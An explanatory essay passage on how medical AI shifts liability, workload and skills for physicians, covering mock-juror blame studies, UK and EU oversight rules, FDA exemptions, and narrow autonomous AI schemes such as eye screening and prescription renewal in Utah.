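Once residents qualify, they become legally responsible for decisions that an AI may have influenced. If a patient is harmed, a lawyer can blame the physician for following wrong advice or for overriding right advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a double bind, and experiments suggest that the two mistakes don't carry the same risk.

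### Blame for following and for overriding

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers study blame by asking people to judge hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public accounts of a radiologist being sued for missing something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if no AI was involved, 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters if the AI had found it.

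The radiologist therefore gained little protection by agreeing with a wrong AI, but was much harder to defend after disagreeing with a correct one. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right. Measuring the AI's local error rate could therefore also help a hospital's physicians in court.

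In a later study by the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed an AI's warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if they had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. This is an argument for commit-first that doesn't depend on accuracy, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. But the radiologist in the second version also read the scan twice instead of once, so jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort.

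Treatment decisions are less one-sided. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented participants with a case in which a chemotherapy dose harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

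| AI's advice and physician's response | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All three groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. For non-standard advice, the researchers concluded that accepting and rejecting were equally reasonable. The two large samples support this conclusion fairly well, but the German physicians' results do not rule out a penalty of almost 0.7 points for rejecting even non-standard advice. All the ratings were on the favourable side of the scale, although the patient had been harmed in every version. The study used one cancer case and collected its data in 2023 and 2024, when people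 knew less about AI.

People sometimes want to blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault for harm among an AI system, its user, the organisation that deployed it and the victim. A third gave the AI some of the blame. After learning that an AI can't legally bear fault, they often moved that blame to the user and the victim. The scenarios weren't specific to medicine, but in a hospital the user would usually be the physician and the victim the patient.

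These results give physicians a reason to follow an AI's warnings even when they doubt them. Suppose an AI marks tiny spots on lung scans, and a radiologist correctly judges that one in 1,000 spots of a certain kind is cancer. Dismissing 1,000 of these spots spares 999 people a needless follow-up scan but misses one cancer, with the AI's warning on file. Ordering follow-up for everyone is safer for the radiologist, because patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed studies, told Penn State that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone bears the cost.

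How often physicians act on this fear is less clear. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric AI, worried about what would happen if their assessment contradicted a suicide-risk warning. But in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray AI at first and soon became comfortable overriding it. They could see the patient's history and earlier scans, which the AI couldn't. These are the radiologists' own accounts from interviews, which can't show how often they overrode the software.

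### What courts and regulators have decided

Physicians have hardly any case law to guide them. *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, confirms that no relevant judgment has yet clarified the standard of care for work with AI. Courts will start from the existing test, under which a responsible body of medical opinion must support what the clinician did, and that opinion must be logical. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report of the first NHS claims to name AI as a possible factor, but a claim doesn't establish that the AI caused harm.

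NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the AI's developer. Its indemnity schemes cover negligence by staff who use AI to treat NHS patients, even if the hospital hadn't approved the tool. An NHS hospital doctor is therefore unlikely to pay damages personally, although the schemes don't cover a doctor's defence against a criminal charge of gross negligence.

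Doctors who use AI can still lose their licence. HSJ (2026), a British health-service magazine, reported that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints without investigation and investigated the other two, one of which it had closed by July. These numbers are small, but they probably understate the problem because patients often don't know that their doctor used AI.

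The GMC says doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take" when they use AI, and it expects them to discuss new technology and its uncertainties with patients. The Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position for US physicians in 2024. Neither position specifies how much checking is enough.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, asked the UK government in June 2026 to change the law. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, it argues that doctors shouldn't automatically bear liability when someone else's tool contributes to the harm. The society has a financial interest in the change because it pays for many of its members' claims. The health department told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that it would review the recommendations. NHS England has warned that family doctors' practices may be liable for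 harm from AI that transcribes consultations.

### The rules on human oversight in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard it if they choose. A further clause, reproduced on activemind.legal, requires that they also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

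None of this binds medical AI yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing says an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which covers most diagnostic software. Article 14 and the Act's other postponed duties will apply to these devices from 2 August 2028 and to emergency triage from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, since only one, on quality management, had appeared by then.

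Article 14 of the AI Act, in its present form, may never apply to most medical devices. In 2026, lawmakers refused to exempt them from the Act's high-risk rules, but a separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework and leave the AI Act a limited role. A general chatbot that a physician opens on a phone may fall outside both sets of rules if its maker doesn't sell it for medical use.

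The Act also gives companies most of the work of preventing automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus on companies doesn't adequately address how design and working context cause it. A company could comply by warning users about automation bias, and a hospital could then schedule so many scans that nobody has time to act on the warning. Article 26 requires hospitals to appoint competent overseers but sets no minimum time for a check.

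In the US, whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a physician can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software. A polyp detector fails the first condition and needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but an LLM that answers a physician's questions with references may meet all four.

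The FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption in January 2026. It had wanted exempt software to offer several options, but it now tolerates a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This won't necessarily make physicians less careful, since the critical care physicians in the sepsis experiment did no better with a list than with one recommendation. The larger weakness is that the law requires only that physicians be able to review the basis for the advice, and nobody verifies that they do. According to Axios, the FDA also published a discussion paper in August 2026 about assessing generative AI devices somewhat as physicians are assessed.

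### Is the physician there to take the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A hospital can easily create one by giving physicians too little time to check an AI's recommendations. Suppose an LLM summarises a patient's record and recommends a drug, citing five documents. Each document takes two minutes to check, but the schedule allows the physician three minutes for everything. The physician can check only one document before signing, and signing makes them responsible for an error in any of the other four.

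Staff worry more about responsibility than about losing skill. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients of Norwegian departments that test nerves and muscles. 70% of the staff were concerned about responsibility when something goes wrong, and 63% about becoming dependent on AI. Only 22 of the staff were physicians and only 11% of the invited patients replied, so the exact percentages mean little. In an earlier European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected to be responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted to share responsibility with the manufacturer.

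Liu and Wu's experiment gives only partial support to the common argument that accountability protects patients because people who will answer for a mistake try harder to prevent it. Physicians told they were fully responsible diagnosed no better than the control group. Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% of cases right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but their confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well. Telling physicians they are fully responsible doesn't seem to improve their checking, and telling them they share responsibility may weaken it.

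Accountability also matters to patients for reasons other than accuracy. Patients and staff in Dunker's survey strongly agreed that health professionals should keep responsibility for the final decision. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened, and the physician who was there can do that better than an AI developer in another country.

The objection is therefore right about many working arrangements, but it doesn't justify releasing physicians from responsibility. It makes more sense to match responsibility to control. A physician who ignores a patient's obvious symptoms because the AI's score is low should answer for that. The hospital should answer if it allowed three minutes for a ten-minute check, and the developer should answer if an update introduced a fault that no user could see. Hospitals also have to protect this division in their contracts. NHS Resolution advises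 them to require insurance from the manufacturer and a clear way to recover the cost of a claim. It also warns that hospitals may face extra liability if they agree to carry the manufacturer's risk.

### Who controls the tool

Hospital managers usually choose the AI, often with advice from a few physicians, and everyone else has to work with it. The blame experiments start after that choice has been made. In the study by Tacconelli and colleagues, the fictional physician consulted the hospital's default system, and the researchers point out that their results don't show whether a hospital should adopt such a system. A physician who thinks the AI is poor can ignore it for one patient but can rarely remove it from the screen.

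Switching off an AI can mean disregarding one answer, stopping the system for a shift or withdrawing it altogether. Article 14 covers the first two but doesn't specify who in the hospital may do them. A sensible rule would let any physician disregard an answer, let the senior physician on duty suspend the AI, and require a committee that includes its regular users to decide whether to resume using it. Without such a rule, a radiologist who sees the software fail on ten scans in a row at 2 a.m. may have nobody to call. In Dunker's survey, 36% of patients worried that staff wouldn't be able to override the AI's errors.

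Hospitals also decide what to record. NHS Resolution recommends an audit trail of how clinicians considered the AI's output and any reasons for following or overriding it. Many physicians will resent the paperwork, but recording both choices is fairer than requiring reasons only for overrides, which makes it easier to agree with the AI than to override it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's marks permanently on the stored images. If the radiologist's reason for dismissing a mark isn't stored with it, a lawyer who opens the file years later will see a warning that the radiologist apparently ignored.

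Override rates are easy to misuse as a measure of performance. Suppose one physician overrides 12% of an AI's answers and another overrides 2%. The first may be stubborn and the second careful, or the first may treat patients unlike those the AI was trained on while the second clicks "accept" without reading. A hospital can tell which explanation is right only by checking which overrides were correct. If it sets a target for agreement with the AI, it takes away the authority that justifies holding the physician responsible.

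### The American Medical Association's five responsibilities

In August 2026 the American Medical Association set out what it thinks physicians should keep, in AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It lists five responsibilities that it expects to outlast changes in technology:

1. Keep patients' trust by listening, explaining and deciding together with them.
2. Use clinical judgment, and answer for the decisions that result.
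3. Take the lead in redesigning care, including which work can pass to other people or to software.
4. See that AI enters clinical work safely, fairly and on good evidence.
5. Train the next generation and keep physicians' own expertise strong.

The statement concedes more than the association's public defence of physicians might suggest. Its stated aim is not to preserve every task physicians do today, and it accepts that technology, other professionals and patients may take over some of them. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Axios that he doesn't consider simply performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine. The fifth responsibility includes preserving the independent expertise physicians need to oversee AI, which makes sense only if they continue to practise without AI.

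Work on the statement began months before the *JAMA* essay that argued for autonomous AI, although Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) presents the statement as following the essay. In its agenda for a meeting in May, the Digital Medicine Society (2026), the association's partner, planned to define physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" and their boundaries. The published statement, however, names no task that a physician may never delegate. Physicians can easily agree that they should exercise judgment, but saying that only a physician may tell someone they have cancer, or stop a treatment, would have started an argument among the association's members.

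It also leaves out who is liable, how many patients one physician can safely supervise, and what happens when a hospital discourages overrides. AMA's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, published alongside it, asks policymakers and insurers to align payment with patients' outcomes and asks clinicians to define the competencies they will need, but sets no dates. A physician disputing the time a hospital allows for checking could quote the second responsibility but couldn't point to a standard the hospital had broken.

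### Which tasks shrink and which grow

Some of physicians' work is shrinking, most clearly the reading of normal scans. The Swedish mammography trial needed 44% fewer readings, though that figure doesn't measure jobs. Physicians are also spending less time summarising records, drafting letters and looking up guidelines. They gain other work, such as testing new software versions, reviewing disagreements with the AI and explaining to patients why they departed from its advice. In Dunker's survey, 59% of staff expected their tasks to change for the better, but 52% worried about extra work from false alarms and disagreements with the AI.

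Radiology has used AI longer than most specialties, but so far it has needed more people. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the UK had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024 and predicted a shortfall of 39% by 2029. The number of UK radiologists grew by 4.7% in 2024, but demand for CT and MRI scans grew by about 8%.

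Clinical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs and radiotherapy, are also in short supply. AI now outlines tumours and healthy organs on many radiotherapy scans, a slow job that oncologists used to do by hand, but the college still put their shortfall at 15% in 2024 and expected it to reach 19% by 2029.

These figures show that AI hadn't reduced the need for either specialty by the mid-2020s, but they don't rule out a later reduction. The forecasts predate the current models, and shortages can hide the effect of AI, because a department that needs 12 radiologists and has 9 will use any time saved to catch up. If AI did displace physicians, vacancies would fall before anyone was made redundant. The number of training places would change last, since a student who chooses radiology now will qualify years from now, whatever AI can do by then.

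Time saved by AI could go to longer conversations with patients or to more appointments. In Dunker's survey, 69% of staff expected a more efficient workday "with the possibility of handling more patient appointments", which suggests that many hospitals would use the time to see more patients. That may be the best use of it for someone who has waited six months for a test, but it is a bad use if physicians no longer have time to check the AI. A hospital that is paid for each scan has a reason to fill all the saved time with more scans.

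### Harder caseloads and fewer easy cases

When AI takes the easy cases, the remaining ones take longer on average. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays, of which 70 are easy and take a minute each and 30 are hard and take five minutes each, for a total of 220 minutes. If an AI clears 60 of the easy ones, the remaining 40 take 160 minutes. The radiologist reads 60% fewer X-rays but spends only 27% less time reading them.

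The department may then refill the radiologist's 220 minutes with X-rays of the new mix. The radiologist would then read 55 X-rays, about 41 of them hard, compared with 30 hard ones before. That is over a third more difficult decisions, with almost no rest between them. If a manager keeps the old target of 100 X-rays, the list will take 400 minutes. Hospitals therefore need to set workloads by the difficulty of the cases as well as their number.

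This could worsen burnout, which AI is often supposed to relieve. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress among breast radiologists, affecting over half of them. It also warns that radiologists who hand over part of their work to an AI they know is imperfect may suffer moral injury, the distress of taking part in care they believe is wrong.

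Junior physicians instead lose practice with normal X-rays. A resident learns what disease looks like partly by seeing hundreds of healthy people, whose lungs and hearts vary more than textbooks show. In the example above, the AI removes 60 of the 70 easy X-rays from the list. El Tarhouny and Farghaly argue that less exposure to common cases early in training stops physicians from developing quick pattern recognition, but they offer no measurements. A department could send residents a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared, without telling them the AI's result. This would take a few minutes a day and would also check the AI.

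### What colleagues think

Physicians who use AI may lose standing with their peers. In 2025 Haiyang Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked 276 clinicians to read about a physician and rate that physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.9 for a physician who used no generative AI, 5.0 for one who used it to verify a decision and 3.8 for one who used it as the main tool for making a decision.

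The clinicians rated a short description and saw no results, so they were judging AI use itself. Their disapproval is partly reasonable, because a physician who starts from the AI's answer gets less practice. But it also encourages people to hide their AI use, as residents do when supervisors don't discuss using it themselves. The ratings may already be rising, since most US physicians now use AI and would be criticizing something they do themselves.

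### Moral judgment

Moral deskilling means losing the ability to notice and weigh the ethical side of a decision. Suppose an AI recommends dialysis for an 88-year-old man with failing kidneys. The recommendation fits the guideline, and the physician checks the blood results and agrees. The physician has assessed the medical evidence correctly but overlooked what matters most to the patient, which is whether he wants dialysis at all. Nobody has asked him, and last year he told his daughter that he wanted no more machines.

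El Tarhouny and Farghaly fear that such omissions will become more common as physicians spend more time interpreting the AI's output and less talking with patients. They suggest "moral reskilling", in which physicians practise ethical decisions and get feedback on them. The idea is plausible but rests on argument alone, and physicians overlooked patients' wishes long before AI. Researchers could test it by giving physicians cases with a hidden conflict, such as the man's remark to his daughter, and counting how many notice it with and without an AI recommendation.

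AI could also have the opposite effect. An AI that displays the question "Has anyone discussed this with the patient?" before it recommends dialysis might prompt a tired physician to have the conversation. A hospital can request this feature when it buys the software, and it costs almost nothing.

### AI that decides without a physician

A few schemes already let AI make decisions without a physician, but only narrow ones. The longest-running is screening for diabetic eye disease in primary care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial of 900 people with diabetes that led to US approval. The AI detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the AI would miss about 26 of them and send about 74 people without it to a specialist. It checks only for this disease, so a patient it clears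 could still have another eye problem. The system's maker has accepted liability for its errors, which removes the double bind for the clinic's physicians.

In Europe, the company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for software that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may do so only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Removing these X-rays makes the remaining caseload harder for the radiologists who read it.

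In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. It covers about 190 common drugs that patients already take, excluding pain medication and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI renews that class alone, and the AI refers doubtful requests to a physician. Renewing a drug is safer than starting one, but it still requires judgment because the patient's health may have changed. A patient who has taken a blood-pressure tablet for years may now have failing kidneys or low sodium, and the AI can detect this only if someone has tested for it or the patient mentions symptoms.

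The Utah scheme runs under a state waiver from the usual rules, and in August 2026 Axios described autonomous care there as poised to grow without any real regulatory framework. Questions about who should pay for such care, and who is liable when it goes wrong, remained largely unsettled. Without an AI renewal, patients who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets, so a fair evaluation would count those missed doses as well as the AI's mistakes.
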